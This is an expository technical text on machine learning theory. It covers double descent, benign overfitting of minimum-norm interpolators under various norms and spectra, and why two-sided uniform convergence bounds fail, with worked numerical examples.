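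Zhou and colleagues prove that the interpolator is consistent whenever λ grows more slowly than n. If λ equalled n, the signal coefficients would be half their proper size, however large the sample. The scale of the junk features therefore matters as much as their number. With isotropic features at γ = 10, most directions are also useless, but with 10,000 examples their variances add up to about 100,000, and a penalty of that size leaves only about a tenth of the signal.

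Han and Xu give the implicit penalty exactly for general features when p is comparable to n. Let s₁, …, s_p be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The interpolator behaves like a ridge regression that multiplies the coefficient in direction j by s_j/(s_j + τ), where τ is the solution of

Σ s_j/(s_j + τ) = n.

For isotropic features, τ = γ − 1, and every coefficient shrinks to 1/γ of its value, consistent with the bias in the table. For the signal-plus-junk example, the same equation gives a τ of about 0.01, which multiplies the signal coefficients by 0.99 and the junk coefficients by about 0.0001. The theory of effective ranks addresses which spectra of variances make this work in general.

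### Does double descent come from counting the wrong thing?

On a plot of test error against p, every parameter counts equally toward the model's complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the second descent in several well-known plots comes from a change in what the added parameters do. They repeated the 2019 experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, using 10,000 MNIST digits for their main results.

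Trees are the easiest case to understand. The original experiment added parameters first by giving a single tree more leaves and then, once the tree could grow no further, by averaging over more trees. The test error peaked where the experiment switched from growing one tree to adding more. For a fixed number of trees, the error had the textbook U or L shape as the trees grew, and for a fixed tree size it only fell as the number of trees rose. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

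The same switch happens less obviously in linear regression. Below p = n, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Above p = n, the minimum-norm interpolator is equivalent to least squares on n derived features, the principal components of the inputs, so the number of fitted coefficients stays at n and further features only improve the components. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of components at another value before adding features, the peak in test error moved to that value. They produced several peaks by alternating between adding components and adding features, and they found second descents in models that never interpolated.

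They also propose plotting the test error against the *effective number of parameters*. In all three methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, and the effective number of parameters is n times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over a set of inputs. For a method that averages the k nearest neighbours, this equals n/k. For the minimum-norm interpolator, it is n on the training inputs, since the prediction at each one equals that input's label. On test inputs it falls as p grows beyond n, and the double descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against it.

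The weakness of this measure is that it is the variance part of the test error on another scale. With independent noise, the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² on test inputs is the variance divided by σ². For 1,000 examples and γ > 1, the isotropic formula therefore gives 1,000/(γ − 1) effective parameters, which is 10,000 at γ = 1.1, 1,000 at γ = 2 and 111 at γ = 10. It is unsurprising that the peak disappears when test error is plotted against part of itself. The measure also leaves out the bias, so it equals 1,000 at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, although the excess risk is 1.0 at γ = 0.5 and 3.5 at γ = 2.

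Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, offer a version that can include the bias. The classical *degrees of freedom* measure how strongly each label influences the prediction at its own input. Every interpolator has exactly n degrees of freedom, whether it predicts well or badly. Patil, Du and Tibshirani instead use the number of features at which ordinary least squares would show the same gap as the model between training error and error on new inputs. In a simulation with 100 examples and up to 300 features, a version of this number fell once the number of features passed 100, and the model with the lowest test error was an interpolator of fairly low complexity. Calculating the number requires an estimate of the prediction error, so it can summarise how well a model predicts but cannot independently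 explain why.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, raise this objection against both measures. They instead measure complexity by how much the model's feature vectors differ between inputs, calculated as one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between them. For models with fixed features, this measure uses neither the labels nor the error. When test error is plotted against it, double descent reappears for random forests and for the random features used in the linear regression experiment. The objection does not apply to Curth and colleagues' experiments on moving the peak, which do not depend on any measure of complexity and show that the peak's location depends on how one enlarges the model.

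Another reason statisticians seldom saw the second descent is that they often measured a different error. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that classical theory redraws the labels but keeps the training inputs. At each input, an interpolator predicts the old label, whose noise is independent of the new label's, so its error is 2σ² with any number of parameters. The signal-plus-junk interpolator also has this in-sample error, although its error on new inputs is close to σ².

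Sources also disagree about whether the second descent comes from lower variance or better approximation. *Double Descent* (2024) attributes it to reduced underfitting, because richer features approximate the target better. Zhao attributes it largely to variance. The isotropic model supports Zhao's explanation, since the excess risk falls from 10.5 to 3.5 while the bias rises. Even in the example with missing features, almost all of the fall after the peak comes from variance. In the latent-space model, however, extra features bring the regression closer to the hidden variables.

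Double descent may matter little for how people train large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that ordinary regularisation and early stopping remove the peak in test error, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find one. This fits the tuned ridge results, where a suitable penalty removed the peak.

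### Does overparameterisation need a special explanation?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of very large models are not unique to neural networks or especially puzzling. All three involve a *soft inductive bias*, which combines a model that can represent almost anything with a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. It can fit pure noise, but it uses low powers to fit simple data. Similarly, the minimum-norm interpolator in the signal-plus-junk model can fit any labels, but it fits as much as it can with the high-variance features.

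Wilson suggests that adding parameters to a network increases the share of well-fitting weight settings that are flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Flat solutions are easier to compress and would be easier for training to find. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks seem biased toward compressible solutions.

Wilson applies a similar argument to linear regression, using the number of large eigenvalues of the loss's curvature matrix, which here is X′X. This number is supposed to fall as p grows past n. Curth and colleagues object that it does not. They are right for isotropic features, where X′X has n non-zero eigenvalues that all grow with p, so the number of large ones rises towards n.

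Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain why some interpolators predict well, and recommends bounds that vary from one predictor to another. To get one such bound, we assign each predictor h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1, and replace ln|H| in the finite-class bound with ln(1/P(h)). A simple predictor with a large weight then has a small bound, no matter how many complicated predictors the class contains.

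Such a bound suits a network that fits clean data in a compressible way, but it works less well with noisy labels. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" to mean fitting noise while predicting well on structured data, a weaker condition than excess risk tending to zero. In one piece of evidence, a Gaussian process, which is a kernel method, fits partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, and its predictions get steadily worse as more labels are randomised, as the networks' did.

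This bound cannot meet the stricter condition. Suppose that noise flips 10% of the labels in a two-class problem. There are about exp(0.325n) typical patterns of flips, and an interpolator needs a different predictor for each. The weights P(h) sum to at most 1, so for most patterns ln(1/P(h)) is at least about 0.325n. The bound on the error rate is then at least √(0.325/2), or about 40%, however large the sample is. The lowest possible error rate is 10%.

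## When does fitting noise exactly cost almost nothing in linear regression?

The signal-plus-junk model has two kinds of features with very different variances, so it is obvious which carry the signal and which only help to fit noise. In most data the variances fall off gradually, with no clear dividing line. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows where the effective dividing line lies for any variances s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … along the principal directions of the inputs, and how much fitting the noise adds to the risk.

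### The effective-rank theorem

Write the labels as y = Xβ + ε, where ε is the noise in the n labels. The minimum-norm interpolator is then a sum:

ŵ = X′(XX′)⁻¹Xβ + X′(XX′)⁻¹ε.

The term with β is what the fit would return without noise. The difference between that term and β produces the bias from the previous section, which we call the signal part of the excess risk. The term with ε produces the variance, which we call the noise part.

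The size of the noise part depends on two *effective ranks*. Both leave out the k largest variances and count how many directions the remaining variance is spread over:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)² / Σ_{i>k} s_i².

If the m remaining directions have equal variances, both ranks equal m. If instead one of 100 remaining directions has variance 1 and the other 99 have variance 0.01, r_k is 2.0 and R_k is 3.9. In general, R_k lies between r_k and the square of r_k.

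The dividing line k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a constant greater than 1. It is the point after which the remaining variance is spread over many more directions than there are training examples. With Gaussian noise, the theorem has three parts:

- If k* is at least n/c₁, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c.
- Otherwise, the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)·(k*/n + n/R_k*).
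- In that second case, the excess risk is also at most c·|β|²·s₁·max{ √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n) } + c·ln(1/δ)·σ²·(k*/n + n/R_k*), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The last bound requires ln(1/δ) to be below n/c. The constants b, c and c₁ depend only on the tails of the input distribution. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the components of an input along the principal directions are independent and *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large values are no more likely than under some normal distribution.

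The noise part is therefore bounded above and below by constant multiples of σ²·(k*/n + n/R_k*). The term k*/n is the error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy examples, as in ordinary least squares. The term n/R_k* is the error from fitting the rest of the noise in the low-variance directions. Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_k* and r₀/n all tend to zero. The condition on r₀/n keeps the total variance small compared with n, so that the estimate retains the signal.

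### Where the two terms come from

The proof generalises the previous section's argument about junk features. Let z_i be the vector of the n training inputs' components along direction i, rescaled to variance 1. Then XX′ = Σ s_i z_i z_i′. Split this sum at k, and let T be the total variance of the low-variance directions, those after k. If r_k is at least b·n, the eigenvalues of the low-variance part of the sum are all within a constant factor of T. The low-variance directions therefore act like a ridge penalty of about T, just as the junk features acted like a penalty of λ.

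With such a penalty, the noise adds roughly

(σ²/n) · ( n·s_i / (n·s_i + T) )²

to the excess risk through direction i. If n·s_i is much larger than T, this is σ²/n, the price of one ordinary regression coefficient. If n·s_i is much smaller than T, it is about σ²·n·s_i²/T². Adding up σ²/n over the first k* directions gives σ²·k*/n, and adding up σ²·n·s_i²/T² over the others gives σ²·n/R_k*. The definition of k* puts the line in the right place, because every direction before it has n·s_i above T/b.

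The lower bound uses the same sum. Bartlett and colleagues show that each direction's contribution is very likely to be at least a fixed fraction of the amount above, so fitting the noise can't add much less to the test error than the upper bound.

### A million junk features, or twenty thousand

In the signal-plus-junk example, with n = 10,000, ten signal features and a total junk variance of 100, r_k is at most 110 for k below 10. At k = 10 it equals the number of junk features, so k* is 10 whenever there are enough of them.

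| Junk features | k*/n | n/R_k* | Exact cost of fitting pure noise with the junk features, divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The last column comes from applying the previous section's isotropic formula, σ²/(γ − 1), to the junk features alone. With 20,000 junk features, the model still has twice as many parameters as examples, but the noise part is about as large as the noise itself, so overfitting is not benign.

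The table also shows the limits of using the theorem to calculate excess risk. Its constants are unspecified, so it gives the rate at which the excess risk shrinks but no number for a particular dataset. In the last row, n/R_k* is half of the true value. If b is above 2 in that row, no k satisfies r_k ≥ b·n, so k* is infinite and the theorem gives only the lower bound of σ²/c.

For the signal, the theorem is much less precise. With |β|² = 5 and r₀ = 110, the expression |β|²·s₁·√(r₀/n) is 0.52, whereas the shrinkage of the signal coefficients really adds 0.0005. Tsigler and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced it with a sharper expression and proved lower bounds of the same order. Up to constants, their signal part is

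(T/n)² · Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/s_i + Σ_{i>k} s_i·β_i².

The sum over the first k directions is the error from shrinking their coefficients with a ridge penalty of T. The other sum is the remaining directions' entire contribution to the labels, which counts as error because the interpolator learns almost nothing about them. In the example, T is 100 and the junk features have no effect on the label, so the expression equals 5 · 0.01², or 0.0005.

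Tsigler and Bartlett also dropped the assumption of independent components, which kernel machines violate because all their features are functions of the same few measurements. They found conditions under which the best ridge penalty is negative. This can happen in the signal-plus-junk model because, with an unlimited number of junk features, the junk acts as a penalty of 100, but the best total penalty is 2. The best explicit penalty would therefore be −98.

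### Which spectra are benign?

Suppose first that the input distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions, and only n grows. The total variance must be finite, so the variances must fall off reasonably fast, but they must also fall off slowly enough that the variance after k* isn't concentrated in too few directions. Only a very narrow range of decay rates meets both requirements.

If s_k = 1/k², the variance remaining after direction k is about 1/k, so r_k is about k and reaches b·n only when k is about b·n. The interpolator would have to learn more directions than it has examples, and the excess risk never falls below a fixed fraction of σ². Exponential decay is worse. If s_k = e^(−k/10), r_k is 10.5 for every k and never comes near n. If the variances fall as 1/k or more slowly, their sum is infinite.

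Bartlett and colleagues make this exact for variances of the form k^(−α)·ln(k + 1)^(−β), where β is now an exponent, not the signal. Overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Even then, k*/n and n/R_k* shrink only like 1/ln n, so halving the noise part requires squaring the sample size, for example from 10,000 to 100 million examples.

The situation changes if the number of directions p is finite but grows faster than n. The second example in the paper adds a flat floor to a rapidly decaying spectrum:

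s_k = e^(−k/τ) + ε for k up to p, and zero afterwards.

With n = 10,000, τ = 10, a million directions and a floor that adds up to 100, the line k* falls roughly where n·e^(−k/τ) drops to 100, at about k = 46. So k*/n is about 0.005 and n/R_k* is about 0.01. Overfitting was harmful with the same spectrum without the floor, and adding a little variance in each of a very large number of useless directions makes it benign.

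The theorem requires the number of directions to grow faster than n and the floor's total variance to grow more slowly than n, since a floor with more variance would shrink the signal. The total also can't be exponentially small in n, because then too many eigenvalues in the decaying part of the spectrum stay above the floor and k* becomes comparable to n. Any total between these limits works, which is why Bartlett and colleagues regard high but finite dimension as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

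The word "typical" needs care here, because collecting more data from one source does not add directions to the inputs, so with p fixed, n eventually exceeds it. The result describes a sequence of ever larger problems in which the model grows faster than the dataset. For a single dataset, benign overfitting depends on k*/n and n/R_k* both being small.

### Heavy-tailed inputs

Most proofs in this area rely on *concentration*, which means that sums of many independent terms stay close to their mean with high probability. Sums of heavy-tailed inputs, which occasionally take very large values, may not concentrate. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) replaces this requirement with a *small-ball* assumption. Roughly, the component of an input in any direction must exceed a fixed fraction of its typical size with at least a fixed probability. This rules out inputs that are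 nearly always close to zero but allows huge ones. The assumption is enough to keep the smallest singular value of the data matrix away from zero, which prevents the interpolating weights from becoming too large. Shang still assumes sub-Gaussian label noise, and the result is a sufficient condition with no matching lower bound.

*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) also relaxes the condition on the noise. For the Euclidean norm and independent features, it requires only a finite fourth moment for the noise and slightly more than four finite moments for each feature. Under these assumptions, it recovers the known necessary and sufficient conditions for benign overfitting in the Euclidean case. Overfitting with the Euclidean norm can therefore be benign even when the data are not Gaussian.

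### Sparse signals and the ℓ₁ norm

Gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods find different interpolators. The ℓ_q norm of a weight vector is (Σ|w_i|^q)^(1/q). It is the Euclidean norm for q = 2, the sum of the absolute weights for q = 1, and the largest absolute weight for q = ∞. For the single training input (3, 4) with label 10, the minimum-norm interpolators are (0, 2.5) for ℓ₁, (1.2, 1.6) for ℓ₂ and (1.43, 1.43) for ℓ_∞. The minimum-norm interpolator tends to have a few large weights when q is small and many equal weights when q is large.

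The ℓ₁ norm suits *sparse* signals, in which only a few coefficients differ from zero. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, studied it for isotropic Gaussian features, the case in which the Euclidean interpolator can never overfit benignly if there is any signal. With d features, the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator is

σ² / ln(d/n),

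apart from an error of at most a constant times σ²/ln(d/n)^(3/2). This tends to zero as d/n grows, which disproved a conjecture that the interpolator is not consistent. The result covers d from about n·(ln n)² up to an exponential of n^(1/5), and signals with up to about n/ln(d/n)⁵ non-zero coefficients.

With 10,000 examples, a million isotropic features, a sparse signal with |β|² = 5 and σ² = 1, the leading term of the ℓ₁ interpolator's excess risk is 0.22. The Euclidean interpolator has an excess risk of 4.96, hardly better than predicting zero. With a hundred million features, the ℓ₁ term falls to 0.11. It falls slowly because halving it requires squaring d/n.

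The ranking reverses when the labels are pure noise (β = 0). With a million features, the Euclidean interpolator then has an excess risk of 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recall a classical fact that helps to explain this: with Gaussian inputs, the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator has exactly n non-zero weights. It therefore fits the noise with n of the d features, while the Euclidean interpolator spreads the noise over all of them. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between a preference for the right kind of signal and sensitivity to noise.

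A norm between the two can keep most of the advantages of both. Adamczak and colleagues recount a 2022 result by Donhauser and co-authors for a signal with a single non-zero coefficient and d = n². A value of q slightly above 1 brings the excess risk close to σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the excess risk for ℓ₁ is of order σ²/ln n. Lowering q to 1 favors sparsity more strongly but makes the prediction worse, even for the sparsest possible signal.

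That result used Gaussian inputs, but Kur and Bizeul (2026) recovered its upper bound, with extra logarithmic factors, for symmetric sub-Gaussian inputs. They rely on the roundness of the ℓ_q ball for q between 1 and 2. The midpoint of two different vectors of equal norm has a noticeably smaller norm, so two interpolators with nearly minimal norms must lie close together. The ℓ₁ ball lacks this property because it has flat faces.

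### Conditions for general norms

The choice of norm has practical interest because widely used optimisers do not all follow the Euclidean geometry of gradient descent. Adam, for example, selects the minimum-ℓ_∞ solution in some settings. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, give conditions for every q above 1, with independent sub-Gaussian features and noise. Let there be k signal features with variances of ordinary size and m junk features with variance v each, and define q′ by 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

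v · m^(2/q′) · k^max(2/q − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q′, 1).

The left-hand inequality ensures that the interpolator learns the signal, and the right-hand one that the junk features can absorb the noise. For q = 2 the condition reduces to v·m ≪ n ≪ m, which agrees with the effective-rank theorem. For q ≥ 2 the general condition also agrees with those that Koehler and co-authors derived for Gaussian inputs using a form of uniform convergence.

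For n = 10,000, k = 10 and a hundred million junk features, the requirements are as follows.

| Norm | Number of junk features must far exceed | Total junk variance must be far below |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁.₅ | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| ℓ₂ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ℓ₃ | 10,000 | 22 |
| ℓ_∞ | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

The number of junk features needed grows quickly as q approaches 1, and is about 10²² for q = 1.1. For large q, the problem is the total variance of the junk features. In the running example it is 100, which is harmless for ℓ₂ but far too much for ℓ_∞. Suppose the ten signal coefficients are all 0.71, so that |β|² = 5, and σ² = 1. An approximate calculation with Barzilai and Shamir's method then gives signal weights of about 0.003 under ℓ_∞. They are this small because a hundred million junk weights of the same size are enough to fit all the labels, and any larger signal weight would increase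 the norm. The excess risk is almost 5, about the same as for a predictor that always answers zero.

The proof shows why the distribution of the inputs matters so little for q above 1. For fixed signal weights, the junk weights must fit a vector of residuals z. By convex duality, the smallest junk norm that fits z is the maximum of z·λ over all vectors λ for which the ℓ_q′ norm of X_J′λ is at most 1, where X_J is the junk part of the data. If the inputs are Gaussian, the distribution of X_J′λ depends only on the Euclidean length of λ. With many junk features, the allowed set of λ is then almost a Euclidean ball, so the smallest junk norm is almost proportional to the Euclidean length of z. The interpolator's signal weights are therefore roughly those given by least squares, whatever norm it minimises, provided that the junk weights dominate the total norm.

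Even if the inputs are not Gaussian, each entry of X_J′λ is a weighted sum of n independent values, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian unless a few entries of λ dominate. The noise affects all the examples to a similar degree, so Barzilai and Shamir can find a nearly optimal λ without dominant entries.

Their most general theorem applies this argument to any norm that meets two requirements on the junk features. The average dual norm of X_J′λ must be nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of λ when no entry of λ dominates, and the dual norm must stay close to its average for all λ at once. They verify both requirements for every ℓ_q norm with q above 1.

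### Where Gaussian data mislead

The argument fails for ℓ₁, and Barzilai and Shamir show that the conclusion can fail too. In their counterexample, every feature takes two values with equal probability, ±1 for the signal feature and ±v^(1/2) for the junk features, with v below 1. The true signal is zero, and the number of features exceeds 2n·2ⁿ. For a suitable sub-Gaussian noise distribution, the excess risk of every minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator is at least σ²·ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, and this lower bound grows with the sample size. Overfitting is benign if the features are instead Gaussian, with the same variances and the same dimension.

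With so many two-valued features, every pattern of n signs is likely to occur among the junk columns. The smallest norm of junk weights that fits the residuals z is then proportional to the largest residual, not to their Euclidean length. To minimise the largest residual, the interpolator sets the signal weight halfway between the smallest and largest noise values (with signs flipped to match the signal feature), whereas least squares would average all n values. A single unusual label can therefore move the weight by half the size of its noise, no matter how many ordinary labels there are.

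This proves that results for ℓ₁ with Gaussian inputs do not carry over to all well-behaved distributions, but the proof uses an impractically large dimension, with more than 3,000 digits for n = 10,000. Simulations by Wang and colleagues suggest that the results can carry over at moderate dimensions. With 400 examples, the excess risk closely followed σ²/ln(d/n) for two-valued and log-normal features as well as Gaussian ones. Barzilai and Shamir give a small case where the ℓ₁ interpolator is clearly worse than those for ℓ₂ and ℓ_∞, using 75 examples and 2,000 features of the form cos(jz)/j. However, those features all depend on one variable z, so they are far from independent.

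### Gradual spectra with other norms

Adamczak and colleagues treat spectra without a sharp break, for all q between 1 and infinity. Their conditions are easiest to read for q up to 2 and independent features. Split the features after the k-th, and let

L = ( Σ_{j>k} s_j^(q′/2) )^(1/q′).

Overfitting is benign if k grows but four quantities tend to zero:

- k/n, the price of learning k coefficients.
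- L/√n times the ℓ_q norm of the first k coefficients of β, which measures how much the hidden directions shrink the signal.
- Σ_{j>k} s_j·β_j², the part of the signal that falls among the hidden directions and is lost.
- n·σ²/R, where R = (Σ_{j>k} s_j^(q′/2))² / Σ_{j>k} s_j^(q′), which is the price of hiding the noise.

n must also stay below a constant times L²/s_{k+1}. For q = 2, this ratio is r_k and R is R_k, so the conditions reduce to those for the Euclidean norm. The features need slightly more than 2q′ finite moments. Since 2q′ is 4 for q = 2, 6 for q = 1.5 and 22 for q = 1.1, the tails must be more Gaussian-like as the norm gets closer to ℓ₁. Adamczak and colleagues also cover correlated features if they satisfy a concentration property and the first k are independent of the rest.

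Suppose the variances fall as j^(−0.2) and the signal lies in the leading directions. For q = 2, the conditions hold if the number of features grows faster than n but more slowly than n^1.25. For q = 1.5, the range is from about n^1.71 to n^2.14. With n = 10,000, these exponents correspond to 10,000 to 100,000 features for q = 2 and 7 million to 370 million for q = 1.5. With too few features, the fitted noise distorts predictions, and with too many, the model fails to recover the signal. A smaller q also requires a flatter spectrum. The fastest decay these conditions allow is about 1/j for q = 2 and j^(−2/3) for q = 1.5.

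A completely flat spectrum fails these conditions unless the signal itself tends to zero. This is consistent with the good results for sparse signals with isotropic features, because those results concern fewer features. For isotropic features, the requirement on L²/s_{k+1} means that the number of features must exceed roughly n^(q′/2), which is a million for q = 1.5 and n = 10,000. Donhauser and co-authors studied the range below that number, where minimizing the ℓ_q norm can still separate a sparse signal from noise. Above it, the ℓ_q norm needed to fit any set of residuals depends almost entirely on their Euclidean length. The preference for sparsity then no longer helps, and only a difference in variance can separate the signal from the directions that absorb the noise.

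## Why do two-sided uniform bounds fail here?

The proofs of benign overfitting in linear regression start from an explicit formula for the interpolator and calculate its risk directly, without using uniform convergence. Zhou and colleagues recall a 2019 talk in which Mikhail Belkin said that no uniform bounds have constants tight enough to explain interpolation, and that there is "no reason they should exist". But theorists may only have been applying uniform convergence to classes that are too large, such as norm balls, so Nagarajan and Kolter studied the smallest class that a uniform bound could use.

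### The tightest algorithm-dependent bound

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may ignore some unusual samples, as long as their total probability is at most δ. Call the remaining samples typical, and let T be the set of them. Training on each sample in T gives a predictor, and H_T is the class of all these predictors. Nagarajan and Kolter define the *tightest algorithm-dependent bound* as

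max over S in T and h in H_T of | risk of h − error of h on S |,

with T chosen to make this maximum as small as possible.

A smaller class would not work, because the bound would then fail to cover the algorithm's output on some typical sample. The definition also assumes full knowledge of the algorithm and the data distribution, which nobody has in practice. If this bound is still far above the risk, every other two-sided uniform bound is too.

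The maximum covers every pairing of a predictor with a typical sample, including samples the predictor was not trained on. Restricting it to each predictor's own training sample would give the generalisation gap itself. In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, each predictor does well on its own training sample and on fresh data but very badly on one other typical sample, which makes the maximum large even though the generalisation gap is small.

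### A linear classifier and a reversed sample

Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two equally likely classes, labelled +1 and −1, with no label noise. Each input has a signal part and a junk part. The signal part is 2u for class +1 and −2u for class −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The junk part consists of D independent Gaussian features, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

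The weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase the output multiplied by the label. The signal weights end up equal to 2n·u. The junk weights end up equal to the sum of the training examples' junk parts, each multiplied by its label.

The classifier is right about a point when its output times the correct label is positive. This product has three components:

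- The signal contributes 2n·u · 2u = 4 for every point.
- A training point's own junk part is one of the terms in the junk weights, so it contributes its squared length, about 32.
- The junk parts of the other training examples contribute a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32·√(n/D). This is about 1 if D = 1,000n.

Now take the training sample and reverse the sign of every junk part, leaving the signal parts and labels as they are. For D = 1,000n, the outputs are:

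| Point | Signal | Own junk part | Other junk parts | Output times correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Fresh point | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training point with its junk part reversed | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 fresh points, but every point in the reversed sample. It has memorised the junk parts of its training examples, which has little effect on fresh points because their junk parts are almost at right angles to the memorised ones.

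Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. To avoid containing both members of any such pair, T would have to leave out at least half of the total probability. With δ = 0.05, T can leave out at most 5%, so a random sample and its reversal both lie in T with probability at least 90%. Training goes badly on rare samples, but excluding those still leaves some sample S for which both S and its reversal are in T. The classifier trained on S has a risk of at most ε but an error of 1 on the reversal, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for every δ below 1/4.

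For any one classifier, a sample this bad is very unlikely. With n = 10,000, the chance that a classifier with this error rate gets every point in an independent sample wrong is about 10 to the power −44,000. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would let us neglect that possibility. For a uniform bound, however, we must exclude the same set of samples for every classifier in the class. Nearly every sample is the reversal of another typical sample, so excluding the samples that are bad for at least one classifier would exclude almost all of them.

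The norm-ball bound already fails in this example. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training outputs are about 36. Dividing the Rademacher complexity by 36 then gives about 0.94 for every n, and the usual factor of two makes the bound vacuous. The theorem shows that a more precise description of the weights would not help.

The spectral bounds from the MNIST experiments fail for the same reason. The bound for each predictor must still cover its error on nearly all samples, including the reversed sample.

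The formal theorem requires about 16,000n junk features for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, but the failure also occurs with far fewer. With D = 100n, the random contribution has a standard deviation of 3.2. The risk is then about 11%, and the classifier still gets every reversed point wrong.

The example is also unrealistic because, with D fixed, the classifier's test error rises as the sample grows, since more examples add more noise to the junk weights. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of giving the classifier the exact signal direction. If it had to estimate that direction from the data, its test error would normally fall with more data, as long as D stayed large enough.

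They also give an example that needs far fewer input dimensions, a two-layer network of infinite width with exponential units and random, fixed first-layer weights. Training on an example x with label y adds y·exp(‖(z + x)/2‖²) to the output at every input z, so an example affects the output most at inputs that resemble it. The number of noise dimensions only has to grow with the logarithm of n. By the theorem's constants, about 22,000 noise dimensions are enough for a million examples and a risk of 1%.

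*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) simplifies the argument. Its inputs are strings of bits, labeled by whether they contain more zeros or ones. The learning rule is built to label every string correctly except the complement of each training string, formed by swapping 0s and 1s. With 41 bits and 10,000 training examples, the rule mislabels at most one string in 220 million. The complements of the training strings form a sample that is as probable as the original, and the rule almost always mislabels all of them. The failure therefore requires only errors that are rare on fresh data, depend on the training sample, and together make up another equally probable sample. It can occur without gradient descent or Gaussian noise.

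### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether ordinary training produces such errors by placing two classes on spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, and stopped once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The inputs have no separate junk features, and the larger training sets have many more examples than dimensions.

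The test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, since each class is spread uniformly over its sphere. The network misclassified every new point, even when there were more than 60,000. If this happens for most training samples, as the experiments suggest, the argument for the linear classifier also applies to the network, and the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is nearly vacuous.

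The geometry helps explain how the network can do this and still predict well. A moved point is only 0.1 from the training point it came from, whereas a fresh point is typically at least 1.3 from the nearest of 65,536 training points. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the decision boundary bulged so far around a training point that the matching point on the other sphere fell on the wrong side. Around fresh points, the boundary usually ran between the spheres.

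Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small distortions near the training data. The simple part would explain the low test error, and the distortions would make the uniform bound too loose to be useful.

In the paper's own checks, the effect depended on the setting. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified all the test data and moved points correctly, so the lower bound on uniform convergence disappeared. The network also misclassified fewer of the moved points when there were too many training examples relative to its size and the input dimension.

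For the wider spheres, they argue informally that real bounds assume little about the data distribution, so such bounds would also have to hold for two spheres close enough together to fit inside the bulges. That may be true, but it concerns a weaker kind of bound than the theorem does. The theorem is impressive because it covers even bounds that use full knowledge of the distribution.

### The norm ball in the signal-plus-junk model

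In regression with noisy labels, the junk weights have to fit the label noise. With very many junk features of total variance λ, changing the predictions on the n training inputs by a vector z requires junk weights with a squared norm of at least |z|²/λ. The noise vector has a squared length of about σ²n, so fitting it requires junk weights with a squared norm of about σ²n/λ.

In the running example, with n = 10,000 and λ = 100, this is 100σ². With |β|² = 5 and σ² = 1, the exact formula of Zhou and colleagues gives a squared norm of 105 for the interpolator, including the signal weights. The inputs have a squared length of about 110, so B·r/√n is 1.07.

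To get a bound for squared loss, the standard method multiplies this number by four times the sum of the largest label and the largest prediction. The largest of 10,000 labels is typically above 9, which alone makes the bound at least about 40, while the risk is about 1.0015. The largest label grows with n, so the bound goes to infinity.

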